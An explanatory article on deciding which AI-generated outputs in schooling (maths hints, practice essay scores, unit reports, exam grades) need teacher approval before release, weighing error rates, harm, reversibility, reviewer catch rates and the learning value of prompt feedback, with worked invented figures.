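# When AI Feedback to Learners Needs Human Approval First: Rules Based on Stakes, Reversibility and Feedback Value

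## What a review rule decides

Schools, examination boards and tutoring companies use AI systems to write hints, score essays and report on pupils' progress. For each kind of output, they need a review rule that states whether a member of staff must approve it before it takes effect or whether it goes out at once. The rules described here are based on three criteria: stakes (how much harm a wrong output would do if nobody corrected it), reversibility (how much of that harm someone would probably discover and undo later) and feedback value (what the learner gains from a prompt response).

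A review rule decides whether a teacher must approve an AI's feedback before the pupil sees it. For example, a thirteen-year-old might answer 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5, having added the tops and then the bottoms. A second or two later, the AI drafts a hint: "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? Can that be right, if you started with 1/2 and added something?" Most teachers would approve this hint unchanged. But the AI might instead have drafted one that tells the pupil to use 5 as the common denominator, and nobody knows which it drafted unless somebody reads it.

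If the answer is yes, the platform uses prior review, in which a person checks a particular AI output and can change or stop it before it takes effect. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of tutoring that worked this way. Eedi is a mathematics platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use, and LearnLM is a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor read each message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or rewrote it before the platform sent it to the pupil.

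If the answer is no, the platform uses immediate release, and the hint reaches the pupil without that check. People may still look at it afterwards. Later review covers all such work, including reading a sample of last week's hints, following up an automatic alert, answering a parent's complaint and hearing an appeal. Each output gets either prior review or immediate release, and later review can follow either. For example, a school might have a teacher approve every report and still reread fifty of them at the end of term.

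Review in this sense is narrower than "human in the loop", a phrase people apply to almost any arrangement that involves a person. Someone who could stop a hint but isn't looking at it is not reviewing it. A teacher who acts on an AI-written report without comparing it with the pupil's work is only reading the report, not reviewing it.

### Approving a message and approving a system

Prior review, immediate release and later review all concern single outputs of a system already in use. Somebody must first approve the system as a whole, which is a separate decision. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes the two in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. IMDA asks organisations to test an agent for accuracy and compliance with policy before deployment, and suggests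 testing whether it stops for human approval where it should. Such tests check that the review rule works but cannot replace it.

Suppose tests show that one hint in a thousand contains a mathematical error, and the school accepts that rate. If the platform sends 100,000 hints a day, about a hundred wrong ones will go out daily, and the school can't tell from having approved the system which hints those are.

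Older tutoring software hardly had this problem. Eedi's ordinary hints are written in advance for common mistakes on particular questions, and the platform can show the same hint to every pupil who makes that mistake, so one careful review can cover thousands of uses. When an AI writes a new hint for each pupil, there is a new text to review every time.

A platform can recover some of it by having the AI draft hints in advance and a teacher approve each one once, though a pre-approved hint can't respond to what the pupil says next. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a similar method for AI agents. Under a "persistent trust grant", a reviewer approves a specific pattern of operation, and later operations that match it go ahead without fresh approval. AWS recommends tying each grant to a specific command or resource,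 and warns against wildcard grants, which in effect remove human oversight from an entire class of operations. In tutoring, a teacher could safely limit a grant to one hint for one mistake on one question, whereas a grant covering all hints about fractions would be a wildcard and amount to immediate release.

### Reviewer hours and tiers

Why not simply have a person read everything? Mostly because of the hours. Assume that the invented platform's 100,000 daily messages each take a reviewer 30 seconds, which is itself a guess:

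100,000 messages × 30 seconds = 3,000,000 seconds ≈ 833 hours of reading a day.

If the messages all arrive during a six-hour school day, the platform needs about 139 people reading without a break. That assumes the messages arrive at an even rate, but real classes start the same exercise at the same moment, so pupils would have to wait. Cutting the reading time to 10 seconds per message still leaves 278 hours of reading. In the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 17 tutors supervised 3,617 AI drafts over May and June 2025, a number the invented platform would produce in thirteen minutes.

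IMDA accepts the point in general terms, calling continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. AWS objects for a different reason. It says that sending every action to a reviewer "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the AI's autonomy without limits. AWS offers no measurements to support the claim about rubber-stamping, and whether it holds for teachers reading hints would need to be tested. If it does, hiring the 139 readers would not solve the problem.

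Organisations therefore sort AI outputs into tiers, each with one rule about human review. Suppose the platform sends 2% of its messages to prior review, releases the rest, and has people read 1% of the released ones later. Reading time falls from 833 hours a day to about 25, which three or four people can manage. The saving is only worth having if the 2% contains most of the messages that could do harm. If the hundred daily errors are spread evenly across all messages, prior reviewers will see only two of them.

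IMDA prints a working example from Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an AI agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it was realistic for a person to review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- Password resets, access requests and the like, about 60% of tickets, go through without an engineer. A reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks.
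- For about 30%, such as corrections to the links between software systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, and an engineer must sign off before anything happens.
- The last 10%, which include security changes, the agent does not touch.

So a tier can also reserve work entirely for people. The case study gives the money saved on licences ($121,000 a year) but no error rate for any tier, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme but provides little evidence of how safe the scheme is. In the first tier, the employee who asked for a password reset confirms or challenges the agent's proposal and knows whether the new password works. Tutoring mostly lacks this safeguard, because a pupil who has just got 1/2 + 1/3 wrong is in a poor position to judge the hint.

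### From levels of automation to tiers of risk

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It is best known for a scale of ten levels of automation, which describes how a person and a computer can divide work. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Levels five to seven matter for review rules. At level five, which is prior review, the computer carries out its chosen action only if the person approves. At level six it informs the person in time to stop the action, so the check depends on whether anyone is watching. At level seven, which is immediate release, it acts and reports afterwards.

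According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study in the journal *Ergonomics*, researchers had traditionally treated automation as a binary choice that gave each task to the human or to the machine. The scale departed from this by including intermediate levels, which attracted interest because they kept the operator involved, and so more aware of what was going on. The choice of level depended more on this concern about the operator's state than on the consequences of each action.

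Current guidance puts consequences first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber-security agencies from five countries, recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the AI itself, decide when an action needs human approval.

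*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps a scale of levels but separates autonomy from agency, which such a scale tends to combine. Autonomy concerns the person's role, which has five levels, from Operator, who commands each sub-task, to Approver, who signs off consequential actions, and finally Observer, who monitors and can intervene. Agency concerns what the system can reach and change. The paper places reversibility under agency, as a property of the action regardless of who authorises it. Its examples are a pending case note that a caseworker can still amend and a completed filing that takes a formal cancellation or appeal to reverse. The school equivalent would be a provisional mark in a teacher's markbook and a grade on a certificate. Having a person sign the certificate may make the grade more likely to be right, but it doesn't make the grade easier to withdraw.

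Safin and Balta also distinguish two ways of bringing a person in. A checkpoint is a fixed pause that happens every time, however good the output looks. Escalation is a pause that the agent starts when it judges that it should not continue. Escalation takes less of people's time, but it fits poorly with the cyber-security agencies' advice because the AI's own judgement then determines what a human sees. Designers can avoid this by setting a fixed rule in advance, such as sending every hint with a confidence score below some threshold to a tutor. AWS similarly recommends that rule-based logic make the final decision on risk, with a language model's opinion as an optional addition, because hostile text in a request could cause a model to label that request low-risk.

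Very little of this guidance is about pupils, and parts of it fit them badly. IMDA lists "sending communications" among its irreversible actions, next to deleting data and making payments. AWS puts external communications in its strictest baseline tier. Read literally, both would hold back every hint, since a hint is a message that can't be unsent once the pupil has read it. Presumably neither organization was considering tutoring chats. AWS also recommends a safe default for when no reviewer responds in time, typically blocking the operation. Blocking a bank transfer overnight does little harm, but blocking a hint leaves the pupil with a wrong answer and no help. A rule for tutoring therefore has to weigh the harm of waiting as well as the harm of a mistake.

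### Formative and summative assessment

Teachers already distinguish two kinds of assessment, and the distinction is relevant to stakes. Formative assessment, such as a comment on a draft, is meant to help a learner improve and does not count towards a grade or qualification. Summative assessment counts towards a grade, a qualification or a progression decision, such as whether a pupil moves up a year or into an advanced class. A final examination is summative, and so is a ten-minute quiz worth 2% of the course mark.

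Whether an assessment is formative or summative depends on what people do with the result, so the same essay question with the same AI score can be either. Its use can also change without any change to the software. Suppose a platform gives practice scores to help pupils revise, and a head of department who lacks other evidence later uses them to decide who enters the advanced class. The scores have become summative, and the review rule the school chose for practice now governs a progression decision. Some laws and company policies make a similar distinction, so this change can also affect which requirements apply.

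### Four outputs from one platform

For example, a hypothetical platform for secondary schools uses AI to produce hints in mathematics, scores for practice essays, reports to the teacher at the end of each unit, and grades for a final examination.

| Output | Who receives it | When it is useful | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths hint | The pupil | Within seconds, while the pupil is on the question | The pupil tries again |
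| Practice essay score | The pupil | While the pupil is still willing to revise | The pupil rewrites, or decides the essay is good enough |
| End-of-unit report | The teacher | Before the teacher plans the next unit | The teacher regroups the class or arranges extra help |
| Final examination grade | The pupil, the school, later a college or employer | On results day, weeks after the examination | The pupil gains or misses a qualification or a place |

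The hint and the practice score are formative, and the examination grade is summative. The report could be either, depending on whether the teacher uses it to plan lessons or to decide who moves up.

They also differ in volume. Hints make up nearly all of the platform's 100,000 daily messages, while a pupil gets one examination grade per subject. However, a mathematics teacher can check a hint about fractions in half a minute, whereas someone checking an essay score has to read the essay. At ten minutes each (again an invented figure), a thousand practice essays would take 167 hours to check, as long as twenty thousand hints.

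Mistakes also differ in how people notice them. A pupil may notice a bad hint on the next attempt, after following it and getting stuck. A practice score that is two marks too generous will probably go unnoticed, because the pupil has no answer key for an essay and no reason to complain. The report goes to a teacher who knows the class and might well find it odd that a strong pupil "struggles with ratios", but who might miss this with thirty reports to read. A pupil who expected a better examination grade has good reason to appeal to the examination board, but by the time an appeal succeeds, the college may have given the place to someone else.

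## How stakes, reversibility and delay set the boundary

Most schools could decide without a calculation to release a hint without review and hold an examination grade until a person has checked it. Practice scores and end-of-unit reports are harder to place. Schools that rely on intuition can also easily miss when a better model, or a new use for an old score, should move an output to a different tier. A short calculation helps with both problems by weighing, for each type of output, the harm that prior review prevents against the drawbacks of that review.

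### Deriving the rule

Suppose the platform releases an output immediately, and the chance that the output is wrong is p. If nobody ever corrected a wrong output, it would do harm H. In practice someone will later discover and undo a share r of that harm, which leaves H × (1 − r). Averaged over right and wrong outputs, the expected harm of releasing one is

p × H × (1 − r).

Now suppose a teacher reads the output first. The teacher notices and corrects a share d of the wrong ones (the catch rate), so a share 1 − d still gets through. Reading takes staff time c, and the pupil loses v by waiting. The expected cost of prior review is then

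p × (1 − d) × H × (1 − r) + c + v.

Prior review is the better choice when this total is smaller than the harm of immediate release, which simplifies to

p × d × H × (1 − r) > c + v.

The left side is the harm that the teacher prevents, and the right side is the price of preventing it. Dividing both sides by d × H × (1 − r) gives the break-even error rate, above which prior review pays:

p\* = (c + v) / (d × H × (1 − r)).

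Review helps only when an output is wrong, but the school incurs c and v on every output, including the great majority that are right. A low error rate is therefore a strong reason against prior review, even where each error does real harm.

Factories have used a simpler version for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy newsletter, explains a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Under certain conditions, a factory minimises its costs by inspecting every incoming part if the defect rate is above a break-even point, and none if it is below. The break-even rate is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. In Deming's example, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, a bad circuit cost $30 to fix, and 0.015% of circuits were bad. The break-even rate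 was 1%, so the company should have tested none. Testing all 60 circuits in each set wasted $17.76 per television.

Deming's ratio is the formula above with a perfect inspector (d = 1), no loss from delay (v = 0) and no later recovery beyond the repair already counted in H (r = 0). It also assumes that a final test will expose every bad part before the product leaves the building. Schools can't assume the equivalent, because a pupil who has learned a wrong method may use it for a long time before anyone finds out.

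A similar rule in medicine has two thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. AI outputs probably have an upper threshold too. If most drafts are wrong, a teacher will spend longer repairing them than writing from scratch, so the work should go in the tier reserved for people.

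### A hint and an examination grade

The numbers in the next two cases are invented. They are in minutes, and a minute of a pupil's learning counts the same as a minute of staff time.

Take the fractions hint first. One hint in 500 is wrong or misleading (p = 0.002). A wrong hint costs the pupil ten minutes of confusion (H = 10), half of which the pupil or a teacher later recovers (r = 0.5). A tutor catches 80% of bad hints (d = 0.8) and needs half a minute to read each one (c = 0.5). Waiting costs the pupil a minute of useful work (v = 1). Prior review then saves

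0.002 × 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.008 minutes per hint,

about half a second, and costs 1.5 minutes. The break-even error rate is 1.5 / (0.8 × 10 × 0.5) = 37.5%. A tutoring system that got more than a third of its hints wrong would not last a week in most schools, so for any system worth using, these numbers favour immediate release. Over 100,000 hints a day, prior review would save about 13 hours of harm and cost 2,500 hours, a third of it in tutors' time and the rest in pupils' waiting.

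For the examination grade, suppose that 5% of AI grades are wrong (p = 0.05) and that a wrong grade costs the pupil 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, in preparing for and taking a resit. Appeals undo 30% of the harm (r = 0.3). An examiner catches 60% of wrong grades (d = 0.6) and takes ten minutes over each (c = 10). Results day is weeks away, so the pupil loses nothing by waiting (v = 0). Prior review saves

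0.05 × 0.6 × 5,000 × 0.7 = 105 minutes per grade

and costs 10. Break-even is 10 / (0.6 × 5,000 × 0.7), or about 0.48%. The examiner in this example is worse at catching errors than the tutor and takes twenty times as long, and review still pays ten times over.

### What moves an output between tiers

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Hint: assumed value | Review starts to pay | Grade: assumed value | Review stops paying |
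|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 0.2% | above 37.5% | 5% | below 0.48% |
| Harm (H) | 10 min | above 1,875 min | 5,000 min | below 476 min |
| Share undone (r) | 0.5 | never | 0.3 | above 0.93 |
| Catch rate (d) | 0.8 | never | 0.6 | below 0.06 |
| Review time (c) | 0.5 min | never | 10 min | above 105 min |
| Cost of delay (v) | 1 min | never | 0 min | above 95 min |

No improvement to the school's human review would change the answer for the hint. A perfect tutor who read instantly would still prevent only 0.01 minutes of harm while the pupil lost a minute waiting. Even if the pupil lost no time waiting, the check would have to take less than half a second, which only software could manage. A more practical option is to lower p before release, for instance by having a program check the arithmetic in each hint. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automation in software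 security, includes such independent checks among its five criteria for how far to automate an action.

Another of the paper's criteria is the time a decision can wait divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If that ratio is below one, a person cannot approve each action separately. This is a useful correction to the formula, which treats v as a loss that grows smoothly, when it can in fact jump. A hint that arrives after 20 seconds may have lost a little of its value, but one that arrives after the pupil has closed the exercise has lost nearly all of it.

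The practice essay score is closer to the boundary than the hint or the grade. Assume that 10% of scores are wrong by enough to mislead, that a teacher catches 60% of these by reading for ten minutes, that waiting for review delays the pupil by five minutes, and that later discovery undoes only 10% of the harm. Prior review is then worthwhile if a wrong score does more than about 278 minutes of harm. A misleading score that wastes half an hour of revision is far below that. But if a head of department uses the scores to choose the advanced class, a wrong one could put a pupil at the wrong level for a term, a harm of, say, 3,000 minutes. Review would still take 15 minutes in total but would prevent an average of 162 minutes of harm per score, so the change in H alone moves the score into another tier.

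A low enough error rate can remove the need for human approval. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector office where AI agents sorted incoming documents and emailed each to the responsible department. At first, a staff member confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the expected number of misdirected documents fell below the level that justified checking every one, so the designers kept human confirmation only for documents the classifier sorted with low confidence. This follows the logic of a break-even error rate, though Safin and Balta give no figure for it.

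Given the invented numbers, the tutoring platform wouldn't gain by sending only its doubtful hints to tutors either. Suppose a perfect filter put all 200 of the bad hints among the day's 100,000 into the 2,000 that tutors read. The error rate in that group would be 10%, still far below the 37.5% needed to justify review, and reading them would take up 3,000 minutes to prevent 800 minutes of harm. When each error is minor, selecting hints by likelihood of error alone isn't enough. A filter is worthwhile when it finds messages where a mistake would be serious, such as a reply to a pupil who has mentioned being hurt at home.

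So far each output has stood alone, and under that assumption the best policy for a uniform group is always to review everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how this changes when errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. In its model, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, c is the cost of a review, and β measures how strongly errors propagate. If h is less than c, the best share of actions to release without review is

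(c − h) / (2 × β × h),

up to a maximum of all of them. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, h is a third of c and the best share is 78%, so people review about a fifth of the actions even though no single review would pay for itself. The paper presents this as a conceptual model and attaches importance to its shape, not its numbers. Separate hints to separate pupils don't propagate in this way. An end-of-unit report that an AI compiles from a term's worth of AI scores does, and that is a reason to review some of the scores that feed it.

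### What counts as undoing an error

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility above its other four criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". The phrase fits a database that an engineer can restore from a backup, but it is easy to misapply in education, where correcting a pupil's record may not undo the error's effect on the pupil.

The value of r depends on how far the harm to the pupil can be undone. A platform can delete a hint in a second, but that does not remove the idea the pupil took from it or return the ten minutes spent adding denominators. The ease of editing the platform's records is therefore nearly irrelevant, except where the record itself does the harm, as a mark in a pupil's file may.

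An error also has to come to light before anyone can undo it. It helps to split r into two parts and multiply them:

r = (chance that someone discovers the error) × (share of the harm that correction then removes).

For the examination grade, r = 0.3 might come from a 40% chance of discovering an error and a correction that removes 75% of the harm. For the practice score, correction might remove 80% of the harm, since the teacher only has to change the number and tell the pupil. But if people discover only one wrong score in eight, r is 0.1. On these invented figures, the practice score is less reversible than the grade, even though it is much easier to change, because so few of its errors are discovered. An organisation that considers only whether an error could be undone will rank the two in the wrong order.

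Some harm goes away by itself. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade if left alone and how far people could reverse it if they tried. The effect of a misleading hint about fractions may fade when the next lesson teaches the same material correctly. The simplest approach is to count such fading as a lower H and keep r for harm that somebody finds and repairs. Counting fading in both H and r would make immediate release look safer than it is.

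Organisations can also raise r by design. In one method, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the system writes to a provisional record, and the change becomes official only when someone commits it. An examination board could release provisional grades to schools and give teachers a week to query them before any college sees them. Safin and Balta considered staging for the document office but decided against it, partly because the human recipients would notice a misdirected email. That reasoning holds only if the recipient can recognise the mistake, and a pupil who is still learning fractions often can't.

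Several reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one. A pupil might receive a dozen scores on practice essays over a year, all slightly too low. Each score, judged alone, belongs in the immediate-release tier because a teacher could correct it in a minute. But if the scores together convince her that she can't write, she may drop history in spring, and by the time someone rechecks the essays, the timetable may be too full for her to rejoin.

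*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends spacing checks along such chains according to how the risk of error accumulates, and placing one before any irreversible action. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, 13 steps is the longest run that guarantees at least an even chance of no error (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). For the history pupil, that means a teacher rereading a few essays before the options deadline, while it can still make a difference. This is far less work than approving every score.

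### Keeping the decision open

The rule so far compares acting now with checking first and assumes the organisation knows p. Often it doesn't, and holding an output back then has a further benefit, because the organisation may learn something in the meantime. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions such as developing a natural area, where the choice is permanent and information about its consequences arrives later.

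The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, gives the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or leave standing until the next period. The forest may turn out to have high or low value, for instance because of genetic information in its species. Waiting and then clearing the forest yields 140 over the two periods, while keeping it yields 320 if its value is high and 60 if it is low. An owner who waits can take the better option in either case, but clearing now can't be undone. Conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out the choice of waiting because it compares clearing now with preserving forever.

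An examination board faces a similar choice when it first uses AI to grade an essay paper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the system has misread one question for everyone. If it has, each pupil would lose an average of 300 minutes if the board published at once, so the expected loss is 30 minutes per grade. Having examiners re-mark every script first takes 20 minutes per grade. The third option is to hold the results for a week while examiners re-mark a sample, and to re-mark the rest only if they find the fault. If the sample and the delay add up to a loss of 5 minutes per grade, the expected loss is 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes. Keeping the decision open therefore saves 13 minutes per grade compared with re-marking everything, the better of the two immediate options.

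This benefit requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will not resolve, and a school learns nothing about hints by holding a single one for ten minutes. According to the forum post, the same is true of delay in general, and waiting often reduces the total benefit and can mean missing an opportunity altogether. A pupil stuck on 1/2 + 1/3 misses that opportunity if the hint arrives after the lesson.

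Arrow and Fisher's argument carries over poorly to tutoring for a second reason. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original argument assumed "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. The sample of re-marked scripts fits that assumption, since examiners can find the fault without publishing any grades. But a school can discover whether a new style of hint helps pupils only by showing it to them, so the cautious course is to release it to a few classes first and watch what happens.

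Refining this term is not worth much effort. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Such evidence is thin even in environmental economics, but if this study is any guide, a school would gain more from finding out how much harm a wrong score does than from calculating the value of waiting.

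### Reviewers who spoil correct outputs

The formula has assumed that a reviewer can only help. Li and colleagues note that people checking AI output sometimes miss its errors and sometimes turn correct outputs into wrong ones. Let s be the chance that a reviewer spoils an output that was right, and assume that a spoiled output does as much harm as any other wrong one. Prior review then pays when

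H × (1 − r) × [p × d − (1 − p) × s] > c + v.

The new term matters most when the AI is usually right, because reviewers then see far more correct outputs they could spoil than wrong ones they could catch. If 0.2% of hints are wrong and a tutor catches 80% of those, review does more harm than good once the tutor spoils more than about one correct hint in 620, even without counting the tutor's time. Examiners can spoil a larger share of correct grades before review stops being worthwhile. Among 10,000 grades, 500 are wrong and examiners correct 300 of them. If they also spoil 1% of the 9,500 correct grades, they add 95 new errors. Review is still worthwhile, but it saves about 72 minutes per grade instead of 105, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.48% to about 2.1%.

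Measuring d and s matters more here than refining the algebra, and how well people catch AI errors is an empirical question. Li and colleagues' analysis implies, without any measurement, that d depends on what the checker can see. In their example, a checker who reads only a paper can't tell whether a work in its bibliography exists, because a real reference and an invented one look the same on the page. A tutor who sees the AI's hint but not the pupil's working is in the same position, however slowly they read.

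### Objections to counting in minutes

The figure for H is often guesswork. Nobody has measured how many minutes of learning a student loses to a bad hint, and the 5,000 minutes for a wrong grade could as easily be 2,000 or 50,000. This matters less for the clear cases, because the hint stays in the immediate-release tier unless its H is too low by a factor of almost 190, and the grade stays in prior review unless its H is more than ten times too high. But the practice score's break-even H of 278 minutes is well within the range on which reasonable teachers could disagree, so the formula does little more there than show what they disagree about. A company that wants to save on tutors also has a motive to guess low. Publishing the assumed values would at least let parents and teachers challenge them.

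A deeper objection is that some considerations do not belong in the formula at all. If a pupil has a right to have a person decide whether they pass, the number of minutes that person saves is irrelevant. The formula values a human decision only for the errors it prevents, and someone who thinks pupils are owed a human judgement will reject that premise rather than any of the numbers. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, has the same limitation because it measures every loss in time. The paper suggests extending the model to money, emotional burden and risk, and exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

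It seems sensible to set limits based on rights and child protection first, and to apply the arithmetic only to what remains. But a mandatory check does not by itself protect anyone. Suppose a pupil tells the tutoring system at ten at night that she is thinking of hurting herself. If the platform must hold its reply until a member of staff approves it in the morning, the rule leaves her without an answer all night. A better rule would have the platform immediately send a pre-approved message with a helpline number and alert a person at the same time. Delay and catch rates therefore matter even to someone who refuses to trade child safety against time.

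The third and most serious objection to the simple formula is that averages can hide rare, severe harm. Suppose that in the hint example, one AI message in 100,000, or about one a day, does 100,000 minutes of irreversible harm. Reviewing every message at a catch rate of 80% would prevent an average of 0.8 minutes of this harm per message. That is still less than the 1.5 minutes lost to review, so the formula favours immediate release even though about one child a day would be seriously harmed.

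Part of the answer is to calculate separately for messages with different levels of risk. Suppose that a filter flags the 1% of messages that mention violence, self-harm or family trouble, and that nine in ten dangerous replies are to these messages. Reviewing the reply to a flagged message then prevents about 72 minutes of harm on average, which is many times the burden of prior review. For unflagged messages, the same formula favours sending the reply without prior review. This approach works only for dangers that someone can recognise beforehand. In this example, one dangerous reply in ten still goes out unflagged, and no filter exists for a danger that nobody has thought of. A calculation for single messages also can't account for faults that affect many pupils at once.

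### A formula or a list of categories

Few organisations calculate anything like this, and most write a list of rules instead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common form, which sorts actions by reversibility and impact and then applies three sets of rules in order. Deny rules always block certain actions, allow rules automatically approve low-risk ones, and everything else goes to a person. For the tutoring platform, a deny rule might stop the AI from sending any grade directly to a college, and an allow rule might let it release hints on listed mathematics topics. Any kind of output that nobody had classified would wait for a teacher.

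A teacher can learn a list like this in five minutes, and a parent can check whether the school followed it. It relies on facts that anyone can observe, such as whether a score counts towards a grade, whereas the formula needs estimates that no one has. Li and colleagues sort tasks into tiers by rating them high, medium or low on four dimensions. They acknowledge that these ratings are qualitative judgements, which is arguably more honest than giving H a value of 5,000 minutes.

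The weakness of categories is that someone has to decide how fine to make them. Rules based on categories that are too coarse block safe actions, as the *Framework* paper warns, while categories that are too fine are a burden to maintain. Coarse rules can also let dangerous outputs through. For example, a category for all "messages to pupils" might release a reply about self-harm under a rule written for messages about fractions. A category is worth splitting when the formula gives different answers for its two halves. The formula is probably best used this way, with designers running it on rough numbers when they draw up the list and staff then applying the list.

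Designers also need to run it again from time to time, because a list doesn't show when it has gone out of date. Suppose an examination board started reviewing essay grades before release when 5% of them were wrong, and a newer model gets only 1% wrong. Among 10,000 grades, 100 are now wrong. Examiners who still catch 60% of errors correct 60 of these, but if they also still spoil 1% of the correct grades, they introduce 99 new errors.

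## What learners gain from prompt feedback

The invented figures for the fractions hint assume that each check takes the tutor half a minute of reading and loses the pupil a minute of learning. If the delay lost no learning, the break-even error rate would fall from 37.5% to 12.5%. That is still far above the assumed 0.2%, so immediate release would be better on staff time alone. But in some experiments people learned more when feedback came late. If a pause added half a minute of learning, it would offset the tutor's reading time, and prior review would be worthwhile at almost any error rate. The case for immediate release therefore depends on whether the delay term v is positive and how large it is.

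### Arguments for speed and for delay

A pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms on the first question of a worksheet will probably do the same on the next nine. A hint after the first question prevents those nine mistakes. It also arrives while the pupil still remembers why 2 + 3 seemed a sensible denominator and has time to try again.

*Focus on Formative Feedback*, Shute's 2008 review of feedback research, describes an experiment by Corbett and Anderson with a computer tutor for programming. One group had to fix each error as soon as it was flagged. Another saw errors flagged at once but chose when to fix them, and a third received feedback only on request. The first group finished the exercises fastest, but all three did equally well on later tests. Prompt correction saved these students time but did not help them learn more, which fits a formula that counts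 delay in minutes. However, no student had to wait for help after asking for it, as a pupil would if a human tutor had to approve each hint.

Kulhavy and Anderson hypothesized that a delayed correction works better because the learner has begun to forget the wrong answer, which would otherwise compete in memory with the right one. Late feedback also brings the learner back to the material after a gap, and people generally remember more when they spread out their study. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (2006) reviewed 317 experiments on spaced study and found that the best gap depends on how long the learner has to remember the material.

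Learners who always get a verdict within a second may stop checking their own work, but the evidence for this is mixed. Shute cites an experiment in which people practised a simple timing movement and received feedback after every trial or after sets of 5, 10 or 15. Those who waited longer did worse during practice but better on a later test. This result may not be typical. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled studies of movement skills and found no clear shift in the effect of frequent feedback between immediate and delayed tests. If frequent feedback made people dependent on it, its advantage should have shrunk or reversed by the delayed test.

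Few experiments have used delays as short as a tutor's check. In one that Shute describes, Schroth (1992) had people learn a concept by being told whether each answer was right or wrong. This feedback came after 0, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The delays slowed learning at first but improved performance on a transfer task a week later. On that evidence, v for a half-minute check could be negative. But Schroth's participants had already given an answer and could think it over while they waited. A pupil who is stuck and needs a hint to continue may have nothing useful to think about.

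### Why classrooms and laboratories disagree

Kulik and Kulik (1988) pooled 53 studies of feedback timing and found that the results depended on the kind of study. Immediate feedback usually did better in studies with real classroom quizzes and learning materials. Delayed feedback usually did better in experiments on learning test content, while experiments in which people memorised lists gave mixed results. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, call the advantage of delay fairly robust for multiple-choice tests in controlled settings, and note that Kulik and Kulik found it in seven of eight relevant studies.

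The simplest explanation is that people in a laboratory read late feedback because the experimenter puts it in front of them. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on testing and learning, points out that pupils in a busy class may have moved on and never look at it. If this explanation is right, a school could recover part of the learning lost to delay by setting aside ten minutes for pupils to read returned work. That would not help with a late hint, because the exercise is already over.

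Faults in the experiments may also have exaggerated both effects. Feedback given later is often closer to the final test, so people have less time to forget it. Lu, Sales and Heffernan argue in *Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback on Learning* that this may have led researchers to favour delay prematurely. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Delayed versus immediate feedback in children’s and adults’ vocabulary learning* (2009) found that delayed feedback still worked better when the experimenters kept the time between feedback and test constant. Learners given either immediate or delayed feedback did better than those given none.

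Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) observed that most research supporting immediate feedback in multiple-choice tests let students who received it keep answering until they were right, while the comparison group received ordinary feedback later. The extra attempts could explain the advantage as easily as the speed. A tutoring platform offers quick feedback and repeated attempts together, so the distinction matters mainly when it decides whether a hint can be delayed, rather than whether to give hints at all.

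The division between classroom and laboratory results also has exceptions. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* reports two experiments in a college engineering course, where students received feedback on weekly homework either right after the deadline or a week later. Those who waited did better on exam questions that posed new problems. The difference in the first experiment was about 8%, roughly the gap between a B and an A, according to The Learning Scientists, a website about research on learning. The students who waited disliked the delay and thought it had either not helped their learning or harmed it. In the laboratory, *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* found that people sorting items by a two-part rule were right 82% of the time with immediate feedback and 74% with deferred feedback.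 These figures probably understate the harm from waiting, because the experimenters excluded 17 people in the deferred group and three in the immediate group for failing to learn well enough.

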